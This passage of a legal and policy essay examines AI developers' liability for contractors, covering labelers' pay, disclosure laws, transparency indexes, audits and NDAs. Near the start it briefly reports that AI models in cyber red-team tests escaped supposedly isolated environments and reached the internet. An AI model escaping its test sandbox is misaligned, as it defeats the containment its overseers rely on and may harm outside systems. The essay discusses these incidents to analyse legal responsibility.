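There is a good argument that some tests qualify. The developer removes a model's safeguards and tells it to break into computers, so the danger comes from the job itself. A developer also has reason to expect trouble. Monroy's *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* warns that jurors may treat unexpected behavior by an AI system as foreseeable. OpenAI's models escaped from an environment the company had described as highly isolated, which suggests that ordinary precautions do not always work. Irregular itself thinks that existing safeguards may no longer be enough as models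 improve.

The related rule on peculiar risks may fit even better. A test in which a model attacks computers needs isolation as a special precaution, much as the heavy logs in the *Restatement*'s example needed anchoring. Leaving the test connected to the internet is therefore more than an everyday mistake.

On the other side, a developer could compare the test to moving the shed in the New York case, since ordinary care would probably have made the test safe. Anthropic's models reached the internet through a connection someone had left open, without defeating any barrier. A simple check would probably have revealed the open connection. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, but developers run so many simulations that even a failure this rare will happen repeatedly.

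The victim would have a weaker claim under English law. In *Biffa Waste Services v Maschinenfabrik Ernst Hese* (2008), the Court of Appeal limited the exception for hazardous work to activities that are exceptionally dangerous whatever precautions people take. A test that is safe when the contractor disconnects the internet does not meet that standard, though a test of a model that can break out of a well-built environment might.

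Another argument is that extra liability would discourage testing, which the public needs. This worry is reasonable for independent researchers with little money, but less convincing for a large developer that needs the results before it can safely release a product.

A cyber test without safeguards seems dangerous enough for the peculiar risk rule, at least if the model can attack real systems, but having a person type provocative questions into a chatbot does not. However, the American exceptions apply to physical harm, and the reported incidents mainly involved stolen login details and access to data. American courts are also often reluctant to allow negligence claims for purely financial losses. A company that had to repair its database would probably struggle to use the exception, while a patient hurt because a test shut down a hospital's computers would have a much better claim.

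## Should developers have to disclose their contractors?

People harmed by a contractor, such as underpaid labelers or the owner of a hacked server, often do not know which developer the contractor was working for. Silva argues that developers should publish which data work services they use and under what conditions.

A developer could disclose its contractors' names, the origin of its data, the workers' pay and conditions, or the violations it has found. The law treats these very differently, and the case for publishing each also varies.

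### Contractors' names

The EU, California and New York do not require developers to publish a list of the firms that label their data. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, covers outside testing but not data labeling. A large developer releasing such a model must summarize how far outside evaluators took part in assessing the risks, but need not name them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar rules. Both laws also require reports of serious safety incidents, but a contractor cheating its workers does not count as one.

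Data protection law sometimes lets people find out who received their personal data. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people who ask are normally entitled to the recipients' actual identities. If a developer sends a user's chats to a labeling firm with the user's name attached, the user can ask which firm it was. An Outlier worker in France could ask Scale which developers received her data, but she would learn nothing if Scale had passed on only her answers, with nothing to identify her.

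International and American accounting rules also give investors some information. A listed contractor must report when one customer provides at least 10 percent of its revenue, but it doesn't have to name the customer.

Workers often have to guess which company their work is for. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) describes a project on the Telus platform called "Spoofy Doo," which paid Egyptians $50 to record videos that looked like security camera footage. Another project paid people in six countries to photograph and film their passports, driver's licenses and gun licenses. Americans received $25 and Indians $7. Neither listing named the client, so people handed over identity documents without knowing who would end up with them.

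### Where the data came from

The rules on where data comes from are stricter, mainly because authors and publishers wanted to know whether developers had copied their work. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must publish a summary of its training content. In the European Commission's template for the summary, developers name large public datasets and list the websites they scraped most heavily, which for most developers means the top 10 percent of domains by the amount of content taken.

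The template's section on scraping also covers crawlers that someone else runs on the developer's behalf. If a developer hires a firm to copy news sites, those sites can appear on the list, but the developer need not name the firm. If the developer instead buys a private dataset that the seller had already compiled, and the dataset is not publicly known, the developer only has to describe it in general terms. A developer can therefore reveal less by buying finished data than by ordering the scraping.

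The EU's voluntary code of practice makes a similar distinction by covering crawlers "used on [developers'] behalf." Its transparency chapter calls for developers to record how they obtained and annotated their data. This record is for regulators and, in part, for companies that build on the model, and the code only encourages developers to consider publishing it.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The summary must cover the datasets' sources or owners, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted work. If the data has labels, the developer must describe the types of labels but does not have to say who made them. A novelist might learn from the summary that a developer had bought collections of books, but would not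 necessarily learn which firm had copied her book.

### Pay, conditions and known violations

No equivalent law makes developers publish what their contractors' workers earn. Companies that must publish sustainability reports under EU law may have to describe serious effects on their suppliers' workers, but they don't have to report pay or working hours for each contractor.

Norway has gone further on known violations. Its Transparency Act, in force since 2022, lets anyone ask a company in writing how it deals with harm to human rights and working conditions in its supply chain. The company must answer within three weeks, or two months if the request is unusually burdensome. The act covers larger companies based in Norway and larger foreign companies that sell there and owe Norwegian tax.

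Suppose a union in Nairobi asks a developer covered by the act whether anyone labeling its data has gone unpaid. The developer may refuse to reveal business information that it needs to keep from competitors, which could include a contractor's name. But no exception lets it withhold information about actual human rights violations that it knows about. An official committee had proposed that companies also publish their production sites, but the final act doesn't require this.

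A duty to disclose only known violations would put careful developers at a disadvantage, because a developer that never checks its contractors has nothing to report. Norway partly avoids this by also requiring companies to check their suppliers and publish an account of what they find. The union could ask what checks the developer had made, and Norway's consumer authority can order a company to comply and fine it if it does not.

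### What developers disclose voluntarily

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they make public. Thirty-four cover the data, labor and computing power that go into a model, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use after release. Seven developers submitted their own answers, and the researchers compiled answers for the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89 percent of the time. The developers could then challenge their scores.

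The average score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The fall is hard to interpret because the researchers changed most of the questions, made several of them stricter and added new companies. But seven of the nine developers scored in both years scored lower in 2025, and some withheld information that they had previously published. Meta, for example, no longer disclosed the instructions it gives to people who create data. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 percent to 30 percent, according to the index's website (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

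IBM scored 95 overall and got every point for the 34 questions about data, labor and computing. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each got at most three of those points, and Mistral and Midjourney got none. IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may want to know what went into a model before they build on it. Its score shows that a company can answer these questions and stay in business, though IBM has less to lose by answering them than a developer competing to build the most capable model.

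Three questions deal directly with people who create or label data. The answers in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* and *Amazon Transparency Report* earned no points on any of them.

| What the index asks about data made by people | Google's answer | Amazon's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who are the five largest sources? | Withheld for safety and security reasons | Explains how Amazon uses the data, not who supplies it |
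| What instructions do the workers get? | Cites general guidelines for buying data work | Says Amazon trains annotators with guidelines, which it does not publish |
| What are the pay, locations and protections? | Lists recommended steps, including pay above the local living wage | "Amazon does not disclose this information publicly" |

Google's answer on pay relies on guidelines it helped the nonprofit Partnership on AI develop. Google says it tested its policies on a few projects before extending them across the organization. The answer is more informative than Amazon's refusal, but it does not reveal what anyone earned, so a GlobalLogic rater could not use it to show that Google had broken its own policy.

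The index measures openness, so a developer gets the point for pay and conditions if it discloses its data workers' pay, the main countries they work in and their protections, even if the pay and protections are bad. The researchers' sample answer describes a contractor that pays workers in Kenya 15,000 shillings a month, half of what Grace said she earned at Sama. A developer also gets the point if it admits that it does not know how its data workers are treated. This rule is reasonable in a test of honesty, but in a law it would reward developers for not asking about their workers' treatment.

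Developers are more open about their outside testers than about their labelers. Wan and colleagues found that five of the 13 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, named the outside parties they hire to evaluate risks. Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba did not. The difference probably has something to do with publicity, since an outside tester makes a product look safer, while naming a labeling firm may prompt questions about wages.

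The next edition could show some improvement, because the researchers aligned their questions with the EU's template and expect the mandatory summaries to raise scores for training data. But the summaries will do little to raise the score on pay and conditions, which the template does not cover.

### Five requests for personal data

Workers can sometimes get information that developers and contractors do not publish. In *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) helped five former moderators, three who had worked for Teleperformance's Kenyan business and two for Sama, use the GDPR to request their personal data. The moderators co-wrote the study. They include Sonia Kgomo and Kauna Malgwi, whose accounts of working for Sama appear above.

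Each worker asked whether the company held data about them, then sent a detailed request for it. If the company held something back, the worker followed up as many as three times. The process lasted from November 2024 to March 2025.

Teleperformance sent very little. Its first reply to one worker contained only its data retention policy. It later sent that worker an appointment letter and another worker a contract, but the third received neither. It gave the workers a link to their payslips, but two had lost their logins when they left the company, and the other could see the payslips but not download them. Sama sent much more, including contracts, confidentiality agreements, training records and some payslips. One agreement arrived without its second page, which Sama supplied only after another request.

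The documents are good evidence of how the companies described the job. Teleperformance described two content moderators as customer service representatives in its paperwork. In a document listing one worker's duties, Sama never used the words "content moderation" or warned about traumatic material, and instead described the work as helping "our community." This somewhat supports Daniel Motaung's claim that Sama recruited people without telling them what they would see, although the document concerns another worker.

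The contracts also contain terms that would matter in a wage dispute. Sama could require employees to work outside business hours for no extra pay. Both companies offered bonuses of up to 20 percent of monthly salary for meeting targets the contracts did not specify. One Sama worker received two one-year renewals and then a one-week extension.

However, five people cannot represent a whole workforce, and a contract does not prove how many hours someone worked. Attendance records would be better evidence, but Teleperformance told one worker that it deletes these, along with performance reviews, once an account has been inactive for 12 or 20 months. A worker who complains after two years may therefore find that the records are gone. The study also contains little information about the developers. Sama's files included records of other companies that handled the workers' data, which might help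 show a client's involvement, but the researchers did not analyze them in the article.

The GDPR does not clearly give every such worker this right. Both companies first replied that Kenyan law applied, and sent documents only after the workers pointed to their European operations. Tighanimine and colleagues conclude that data flowing into or out of the EU brings a company under the GDPR. That seems too broad, because for a worker outside the EU, whether the GDPR applies depends mainly on whether the employer handled the data in the context of a European office's activities. Teleperformance has its headquarters in Paris and Sama has an office in the Netherlands, so these workers had a plausible argument. A contractor with no European office could more easily refuse.

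### Trade secrets, poaching and security

Developers say disclosure would help their competitors. In the transparency index, the answer for Anthropic on 27 questions was that the information is proprietary. xAI sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law, partly because xAI had described its secrets too vaguely.

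A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The details of a data order can easily qualify. If Google asked a contractor for 40,000 hours of medical conversations in Swahili, a competitor could guess what Google was planning. Google reportedly left Scale to stop Meta from learning such details. But Google's use of Scale was already public, and that alone revealed very little about its plans.

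Contractors' names are also hard to keep secret because so many people know them. Sama has named some of its clients, and a contractor's employees often know whose software they are using. Silva points out that Amazon recommends labeling firms by name to customers of its cloud business. Amazon checks those firms' cybersecurity and whether their employees sign confidentiality agreements, but does not appear to check how they treat workers. The recommended firms may not be the ones Amazon uses for its own models, so the list does not replace disclosure.

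The risk of poaching is a better objection in some cases. If a small firm of cardiologists writes medical answers for one developer, competitors who learn the firm's name also learn what the developer is working on and whom to hire. This matters much less for large labeling firms, because most already serve several developers. A contractor with more offers could also refuse a low price more easily, which would cost the developer money but might be good for the workers.

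Google objects mainly on security grounds. It told the index that detailed reports about training data give attackers "a roadmap" to reconstruct or manipulate the data. Someone who knew which firm rated Gemini's answers could take a job there and deliberately give bad ratings, or try to hack the firm. The risk is real, but secrecy offers limited protection when labeling platforms recruit thousands of strangers online and people sell access to their accounts. A developer would need to check for bad ratings even if it kept the firm's name secret.

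The security risk of disclosure also depends on how much detail a developer gives. Wan and colleagues observe that Google and Anthropic disclose how they protect their models from theft, although both companies refuse to answer other questions on security grounds. If they can describe those defenses in general terms without helping thieves, they can probably name a labeling firm without publishing its guidelines or office layout.

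Clothing companies once raised similar objections to naming their factories. Nike published its list in 2005, after years of resisting, and many other brands have since done the same. Their experience suggests that companies can overestimate the commercial harm of disclosure, though the comparison is imperfect because a contractor's bad work can corrupt a chatbot, a risk clothing companies don't face. GIZ notes that the AI industry still has no public disclosure of suppliers comparable to the clothing industry's.

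### Telling only a regulator

A developer could give the full list to a regulator in confidence. The regulator could see prices and order sizes too sensitive to publish, and compare what several developers reported about the same contractor. If three developers each paid a contractor for 1,000 full-time workers and the contractor employed only 1,500, the regulator would have reason to ask who was doing the rest of the work.

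Disclosing contractors only to a regulator would satisfy most of the objections about competition, but a secret list is hard to correct because workers can't see what it leaves out. A labeler who sees that a public list omits her employer can tell a journalist or a union. The choice of regulator also matters. The EU's AI Office can ask how a developer annotated its data, but it is not a labor inspectorate and has no particular reason to pursue unpaid wages in Nairobi.

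Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly rely on confidential disclosure, which cannot create public trust by itself. It draws on a review of more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports covering 13 developers, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). The report is about what happens after developers release their models, not about contractors, but its argument applies at least as well to data work, where the people best able to spot a false disclosure are workers outside the regulator's country.

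A developer could also tell only the people affected. Contractors could give workers the client's name when they accept a job, as the sociologist Milagros Miceli recommended in an interview with Dias. This would help workers who want to complain under the German supply chain act but do not know which company to name, though it would not help a novelist or the owner of a hacked server. In England, a victim can ask a court to order a company that was mixed up in a wrong, even innocently, to identify the wrongdoer, but the victim has to know which company that is and be able to pay a lawyer.

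A combination seems better than any of these alone. Developers could publish their contractors' names once a year, but wait longer to name a small specialist firm if its name would reveal an unreleased product. They could publish pay ranges by country, and give prices, order sizes and audit findings to a regulator. Workers would learn the client's name before they started. The strongest objections are to publishing the details of orders, which this arrangement would keep confidential.

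### Who can use the information

A complete list of contractors would not by itself get workers paid. In the earlier example, a bankrupt employer owes 100 labelers $80,000 for waiting time. If they discover that the client was Google, they can write to Google, contact reporters or look for a lawyer. But they cannot make Google pay unless a law makes it liable, and a lawyer may not take a case worth $800 per person. The moderators who obtained their contracts from Sama also need legal advice on whether their confidentiality agreements let them use the documents.

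Public pressure sometimes works without a lawsuit, but it depends on people caring and having an alternative. A shopper can buy a different shirt, but someone whose employer has chosen the office chatbot cannot easily switch, and other developers may use the same labeling firm. Pressure can also lead a developer to drop a contractor after bad publicity, which leaves the workers without jobs.

The clothing industry adopted a stronger arrangement after the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people. Brands and unions signed a legally binding agreement on fire and building safety, under which independent engineers inspected factories and published the results. Most importantly, unions could take a brand to arbitration if it did not do its part to get dangerous factories repaired. In 2018 one brand settled such a case for $2.3 million, most of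 it for repairs at more than 150 factories. The settlement kept the brand's name secret. GIZ points out that AI supply chains have no equivalent agreement.

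## Do audit rights uncover misconduct?

Without an agreement like the Bangladesh one, a developer usually depends on an audit right to learn how a contractor treats its workers. An audit right lets the developer inspect the contractor's records, premises or practices. Most audit rights come from contracts and a few from statutes. The developer does not have to use them, and even regular audits can miss serious misconduct.

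### What an audit clause contains

An audit clause has to specify what the developer may check. If it covers only data security, an auditor can test a labeling firm's passwords but cannot read its payroll. The clause should also set a notice period. Two weeks is long enough for a manager to alter the records and tell workers what to say, so a good clause allows some unannounced visits. The auditor also needs the original records and the right to talk to workers without a manager present.

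An audit right in Google's contract with GlobalLogic would not cover the staffing agencies that employ some of its raters, because the contract does not bind them. GlobalLogic would have to put the same right into its own contracts with the agencies. The clause should also set consequences, such as a deadline for the contractor to repay workers and a right to withhold money if it misses the deadline.

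Runyon (2025), in *Human Layer of AI*, adds that companies buying data work should share the cost of audits and examine their own prices, deadlines and payment terms. A developer may be reluctant to put that in a contract, because an auditor who finds unpaid overtime could then report that the developer's deadline caused it.

Article 28 of the GDPR is a good model of an audit right required by statute. It applies when one company processes personal data on another's behalf, as a labeling firm does when it rates users' chats for a developer. Their contract must oblige the firm to give the developer all the information needed to show its compliance, and to allow and contribute to audits by the developer or an auditor the developer appoints. The firm needs the developer's written authorization to use a subcontractor, must impose the same data protection duties on it, and is liable to the developer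 if the subcontractor doesn't meet them. A breach of Article 28 can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 28 of the GDPR does not specify a notice period or how often audits should happen. Instead of allowing a visit, many firms offer a certificate from an auditor they chose themselves. The audits also cover only personal data, so an auditor could report that a supervisor had copied users' chats onto a laptop without reporting that the people rating those chats had not been paid.

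A labor law could borrow the structure of Article 28 and add rules on pay, hours and health. It could also adapt the rule that a firm must tell its client immediately if it thinks an instruction would break data protection law. A labeling firm would then have to warn the developer if the price was too low to pay legal wages, and the developer could not later claim it didn't know.

### What an auditor of remote labeling needs to see

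Most of the evidence about remote labeling is in software, where a factory inspector would not look, and summaries of that evidence can mislead. Suppose a platform pays 10 cents a task and a worker completes 200 tasks in a day. The software records five hours of work on those tasks, so the platform reports earnings of $4 an hour. But the platform rejected 40 of the tasks and paid nothing for them, and the worker spent another three hours reading instructions and waiting. She earned $16 for eight hours, or $2 an hour.

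An auditor looking for unpaid work would need the full task log, including rejected work and the reasons for rejection, along with login times and payments. Knowing whether the client kept and used the rejected labels would also help. Waiting time is harder to measure, because workers may be logged in to two platforms at once or doing chores between tasks.

If the work involves disturbing content, the auditor would need to know what kinds each worker saw, for how long, and whether they could blur or skip it. The logs could also show whether workers had time to see a counselor.

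The logs also leave things out. Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2023) studied two data annotation centers in India between June and August 2022. Managers there tracked tasks, working time and quality, and the clients largely controlled what the managers tracked. A log designed for a client may record every label but not the half hour two workers spent discussing a confusing image. An auditor should therefore compare the logs with what workers say.

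noyb's complaints about Outlier suggest that more logging is not always better for workers. An auditor can calculate hourly pay from records that contain no names or minute-by-minute screenshots.

Some developers already have much of this evidence. Microsoft runs UHRS, so it should be able to see how long people spend on tasks there without inspecting Clickworker. If Grace's account is accurate, Meta had records of the breaks Sama's staff took and needed only the payroll to work out their hourly pay.

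Audits of other contractors would need different records. An auditor can use a scraping firm's logs to check which sites its software visited and whether it got past a login page. The incidents involving Irregular showed that the important check at a red-teaming firm is whether the test environment is really isolated.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on the audited company for work has a reason to write a favorable report. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether changing this arrangement would make auditors report more honestly. They worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year.

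The system already had formal safeguards. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, well below the usual cost of taking and analyzing the samples, so some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements.

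The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- **Payment.** The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work.
- **Rechecks.** Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
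- **Bonuses.** In the second year, auditors whose readings were close to the engineers' earned more.

Under the old system, 29 percent of readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution standard. Many of the reported figures were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same auditors were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people.

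The plants also polluted less, with average emissions falling by 0.21 standard deviations. This was modest compared with the differences between plants, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed, though they have some non-experimental evidence that the bonuses helped.

This is strong evidence that a contractor should not choose and pay its own auditor, but it doesn't show that the developer should do so, since a developer may also prefer a clean report. Several developers could pay into a common fund that assigned auditors at random and repeated some of their checks. At $100,000 per audit, as in the earlier example, auditing all 30 contractors on Silva's list would cost $3 million a year, plus the cost of the repeated checks.

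The results might be weaker for data work than for pollution, for two reasons. First, an engineer can repeat a pollution reading and an auditor can recalculate hourly pay, but it is harder to recheck whether a worker was afraid to complain. Second, the regulator in Gujarat could fine or close the plants, but no regulator would normally receive an audit of a labeling firm in Nairobi, so more honest reports might have less effect.

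### Factories that passed inspection

Companies have commissioned audits of clothing and electronics factories for decades. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed nearly 17,000 supplier audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit, when an auditor had visited the factory before, and when the audit team was less experienced, less trained or all male. The study compares existing audits, so it is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the Gujarat trial. But its finding about payment agrees with the trial, and its other findings suggest that a developer should rotate auditors and send teams that include women.

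Some audits have failed disastrously. In September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows. About three weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a private standard for working conditions, including health and safety.

That November, a fire at the Tazreen factory in Bangladesh killed at least 112 people. An audit for Walmart had rated the factory high risk in 2011. Walmart said a supplier had later used the factory without its permission. The audit had found danger but did not protect the workers when orders kept arriving through a subcontractor.

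The Bangladesh Accord, signed after the Rana Plaza collapse, worked differently from these private audits. By October 2014 its engineers had inspected 1,106 factories and found more than 80,000 safety problems, or about 72 per factory. Brands had to help ensure that factories could afford repairs, and they had to stop buying from factories that refused to make them. Repairs often took longer than planned, but by 2021 factories had fixed more than 90 percent of the problems found in the first inspections, by the Accord's own count.

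No randomized trial tested the Accord, and the Bangladeshi government and other groups were also working on factory safety at the time. Still, its success probably owes a lot to the duty to pay for and complete repairs, which private audits usually don't impose. The Accord focused on building and fire safety, which engineers can check objectively. A similar agreement for data work could require developers to help pay for counseling and back wages, but inspectors would find it harder to agree on how much counseling is enough.

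### Fairwork's scores

Fairwork's assessments are the closest thing data work has to independent audits. Fairwork scores companies on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation, with up to two points for each. A company must earn the first point in a category to get the second. According to Fairwork's *Scale / Remotasks (Cloudwork)*, the two points for pay require a platform to pay on time for all completed work and to pay at least the local minimum wage. Because Fairwork awards points only for verifiable evidence, a missing pay point may mean that workers earn too little, or only that there was no proof that they earn enough.

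Sama invited Fairwork to assess its East African operations in 2023. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fairwork AI report improving employment conditions for invisible internet workers*, Sama was a certified B Corp, a private label for socially responsible companies, and had a reputation for being ethical, but it earned no points in the initial evaluation. Fairwork raised the score to 5 out of 10 after Sama supplied more evidence and made 24 changes to its policies and practices. Because the increase reflects both the added evidence and the changes, the higher score alone is not a measure of how much workers' lives improved.

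Humans in the Loop, another data labeling company, scored 6 after making its own changes. Fairwork (2025) credits the company's willingness to put researchers in touch with its subcontractors, who supplied evidence and helped the researchers find workers to interview. The company could have refused, because Fairwork has no legal right to enter an office or demand payroll records.

Online platforms have scored lower. TRPlane lists older scores of 3 for Appen, 1 each for Clickworker and Scale's Remotasks, and 0 for Amazon's Mechanical Turk. None of the 16 platforms that Fairwork rated in 2025 met the minimum standards under all five headings, according to Allwork.Space's *Report Finds Widespread Worker Exploitation in Online Gig Economy* (2025).

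Scale's complaint that Fairwork's scoring is "overly subjective in key areas" has some merit. Deciding whether a platform has a fair process for suspending accounts takes judgment, and careful assessors might disagree. The older ratings also drew on a survey of just 752 workers in 94 countries, an average of eight per country, which is too few to show whether a platform pays the minimum wage in each.

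But the objection is weak on pay. Once people agree on which hours count, checking whether someone earned the minimum wage is mostly arithmetic. Scale has the task logs and payment records, and could give them to an independent auditor if it thinks Fairwork is wrong. Its assurance to SOMO about the minimum wage would be much more convincing if an auditor had confirmed it.

### Microsoft's assessment of its AI suppliers

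In 2024 Microsoft commissioned a human rights impact assessment of how it develops and uses generative AI. Silva reports that the assessment identified low wages, unpaid labor and unsafe conditions as risks for data workers. Microsoft has published an executive summary, according to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up*. An assessment like this can help a company decide where to look, but it does not establish what a particular contractor pays its workers.

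Microsoft's *Human Rights Transparency Report 2025* (2025) describes how the company monitors more than 16,000 direct suppliers. Depending on the risk, Microsoft may send a questionnaire, review documents or arrange a visit. The report also describes contracts in which suppliers agree to be audited and to audit their own suppliers, though its example concerns companies that make devices.

Microsoft publishes the number of problems it found in its 2025 financial year and how many its suppliers had resolved:

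| Subject | Problems found | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours and rest days | 75 | 68 |
| Emergency preparedness | 65 | 63 |
| Fair pay | 50 | 46 |
| Freedom of association | 2 | 2 |
| Retaliation against human rights defenders | 2 | 2 |

Microsoft deserves some credit for publishing these figures, which show that monitoring finds problems with pay and hours, but not whether any of those problems involved data work. The small number of findings about unions and retaliation is also suspicious. Auditors probably miss more of these problems because a frightened worker is harder to notice than a missing exit sign, though it is possible that suppliers respect workers' right to organize much better than they prepare for fires.

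To reach workers another way, Microsoft had an outside firm run an anonymous phone survey at 40 suppliers of its devices business, and 18,305 of the 54,938 workers responded. Some of the suppliers then drew up plans based on the results and completed 555 improvements. The two-thirds who did not answer may have had different experiences, and the number of improvements is a poor measure of their importance.

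A similar survey could work well for labelers, because Microsoft could invite everyone who logs in to UHRS. An outside organization would have to run it, since labelers who fear losing their accounts are unlikely to tell Microsoft or Clickworker the truth. Microsoft could then compare the labelers' answers about unpaid time with its task records.

### Can an audit make the developer liable?

An audit is less likely to create the control that makes a developer liable than its lawyers might fear. A general right to inspect is not retained control, and it did not make Wal-Mart the employer of its suppliers' workers. The greater risk comes from what the developer does after the audit. A report it ignores is evidence that it knew of the danger, and if it rewrites the contractor's shifts, it takes control of part of the work.

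The Canadian case *Das v. George Weston* shows how an audit can miss a danger outside its scope. Loblaws, a Canadian retailer, bought clothes from a factory in the Rana Plaza building and hired the certification company Bureau Veritas to inspect the factory in 2011 and 2012. BHR Law's *Das v George Weston* explains that Loblaws chose a "basic social audit" both times, which covered some workplace safety but not whether the building was sound. After the building collapsed, survivors and victims' families sought $2 billion from Loblaws, Bureau Veritas and others. They argued that Loblaws had taken on a duty to protect workers by adopting a social responsibility policy, according to *Corporate Social Responsibility and the Rana Plaza Class Action* by Bennett Jones, the law firm that defended Bureau Veritas.

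The claimants lost in 2017 and again on appeal in 2018. *Ontario Court Holds Law of Bangladesh Applies to Rana Plaza Collapse Claim* explains that the appeal court applied Bangladeshi law, under which most of the claims were too late and the rest were bound to fail. The Supreme Court of Canada (2019) refused to hear a further appeal.

The claimants had relied on English decisions about parent companies and their subsidiaries. Apparel Insider's *Canadian court dismisses Rana Plaza class action* lists the appeal court's four reasons why Loblaws was different from those parent companies: it had little control over the factories, was in a different business, knew no more than the factories did about structural safety, and had not undertaken to check the building's structure. Law Times' *No duty of care on service provider to third party* adds that any duty to the workers could go no further than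 what the defendants had undertaken to do.

*Das* should reassure developers that are afraid to audit at all, because commissioning two audits did not make Loblaws responsible for everything the auditors missed. The trial judge was concerned about discouraging responsible investment abroad, according to Mondaq's *Who Is My Neighbour*. But the decision may discourage thorough audits, because it gives companies a reason to keep them narrow. The workers would have had a better case if Loblaws had asked for a structural inspection and the inspector had carelessly missed the danger. A developer that checks only data security can likewise say that it never undertook to look after anyone's health.

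Some developers would find it harder than Loblaws did to rely on those four reasons. A developer that supplies the software and times the workers has more control than a clothing retailer. It may also know much more than the labeling firm about what is in the next batch of videos. *Das* is a better guide for a developer that buys finished datasets, though it does not bind courts outside Ontario.

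A non-delegable duty would remove most of a developer's incentive not to audit its contractors. Suppose a contractor's carelessness causes $200,000 in injuries a year, the contractor cannot pay, and a $30,000 audit would let the developer prevent half of the injuries. Under a fault-based rule, a developer that never audits may pay nothing, while one that does spends $30,000 and could be liable for injuries it knew about and failed to prevent. Under a non-delegable duty, the developer would be liable either way, so it would pay $200,000 without an audit and $130,000 with one, including the cost of the audit. The incentive to audit would be weaker if the contractor had enough money or insurance to repay the developer.

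The EU directive deals with the same problem by penalizing companies that do not look for misconduct. A legislature could also bar claimants from using audit reports as evidence when the developer promptly fixed what the auditor found. Similarly, US federal courts already bar claimants from using safety improvements made after an accident to prove negligence. But protecting audit reports would take evidence away from workers who already struggle to get records. A non-delegable duty would encourage audits and still let injured workers use the results.

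## Can a non-disclosure agreement serve as a shield?

Many data workers have signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to reveal certain information. Some believe it covers everything about the job, so they may refuse to talk even to an auditor with full access to the contractor's office. Their silence can protect the developer too, because a developer that never hears about an abuse can more easily say it did not know.

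Data work usually involves two non-disclosure agreements. One, between the worker and the contractor, can keep pay, hours and injuries out of public view. The other, between the contractor and the developer, is usually part of a longer contract and can hide the developer's name, prices and instructions. Courts seldom let either agreement conceal a crime or block an investigation, but a worker who is afraid to speak may never learn this.

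### What the agreements cover

Tighanimine and colleagues obtained the NDAs of two former Sama moderators. The agreements are described as "mutual," but they treat employee information and anything about the company's operations as confidential, which, read literally, includes a worker's own hours and targets. The duty lasts five years after the job ends, and Sama can ask a court to order a former worker to stay silent. Neither moderator got a copy when hired. The first copy Sama sent to one of them was missing the page with the five-year term and the clause about court orders.

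Dias reports that under Appen's terms, workers must not "participate in groups or chats" outside the company's own channels to discuss confidential information. People who work alone at home have few other ways to meet colleagues. Some evidently ignore the rule, since Dias found workers to interview through such groups.

Agreements between developers and contractors are harder to find. They typically require the contractor to protect the developer's data and plans, and to bind its own staff to similar terms. The agreements themselves can be public. Anthropic publishes its standard contract for companies that provide it with services, the *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024), on its website, while a separate document describes each order.

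When a contractor keeps its client's name secret, its workers cannot object to working for that client. Dias cites an investigation that found gig workers in Africa had unknowingly helped the US military. Appen was one of the suppliers to the unit involved.

Clients also encourage contractors to make workers sign NDAs. Silva found that Amazon checks for signed NDAs at the labeling firms on its cloud marketplace, but apparently not for fair treatment of workers. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says it also regularly audits the firms' security. One of the firms, iMerit, advertises on its page *AWS Sagemaker ground truth* that its full-time workforce "works under NDA" (iMerit).

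A customer sending medical scans to strangers would reasonably want them to sign an NDA. But if Amazon can check that every labeler has signed one, it could also ask whether every labeler earns the minimum wage. Amazon may make labor checks that its promotional material does not mention. However, its supply chain standards apply to its own suppliers, and a firm that sells to Amazon's customers may not count as one.

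### What workers say they could not do

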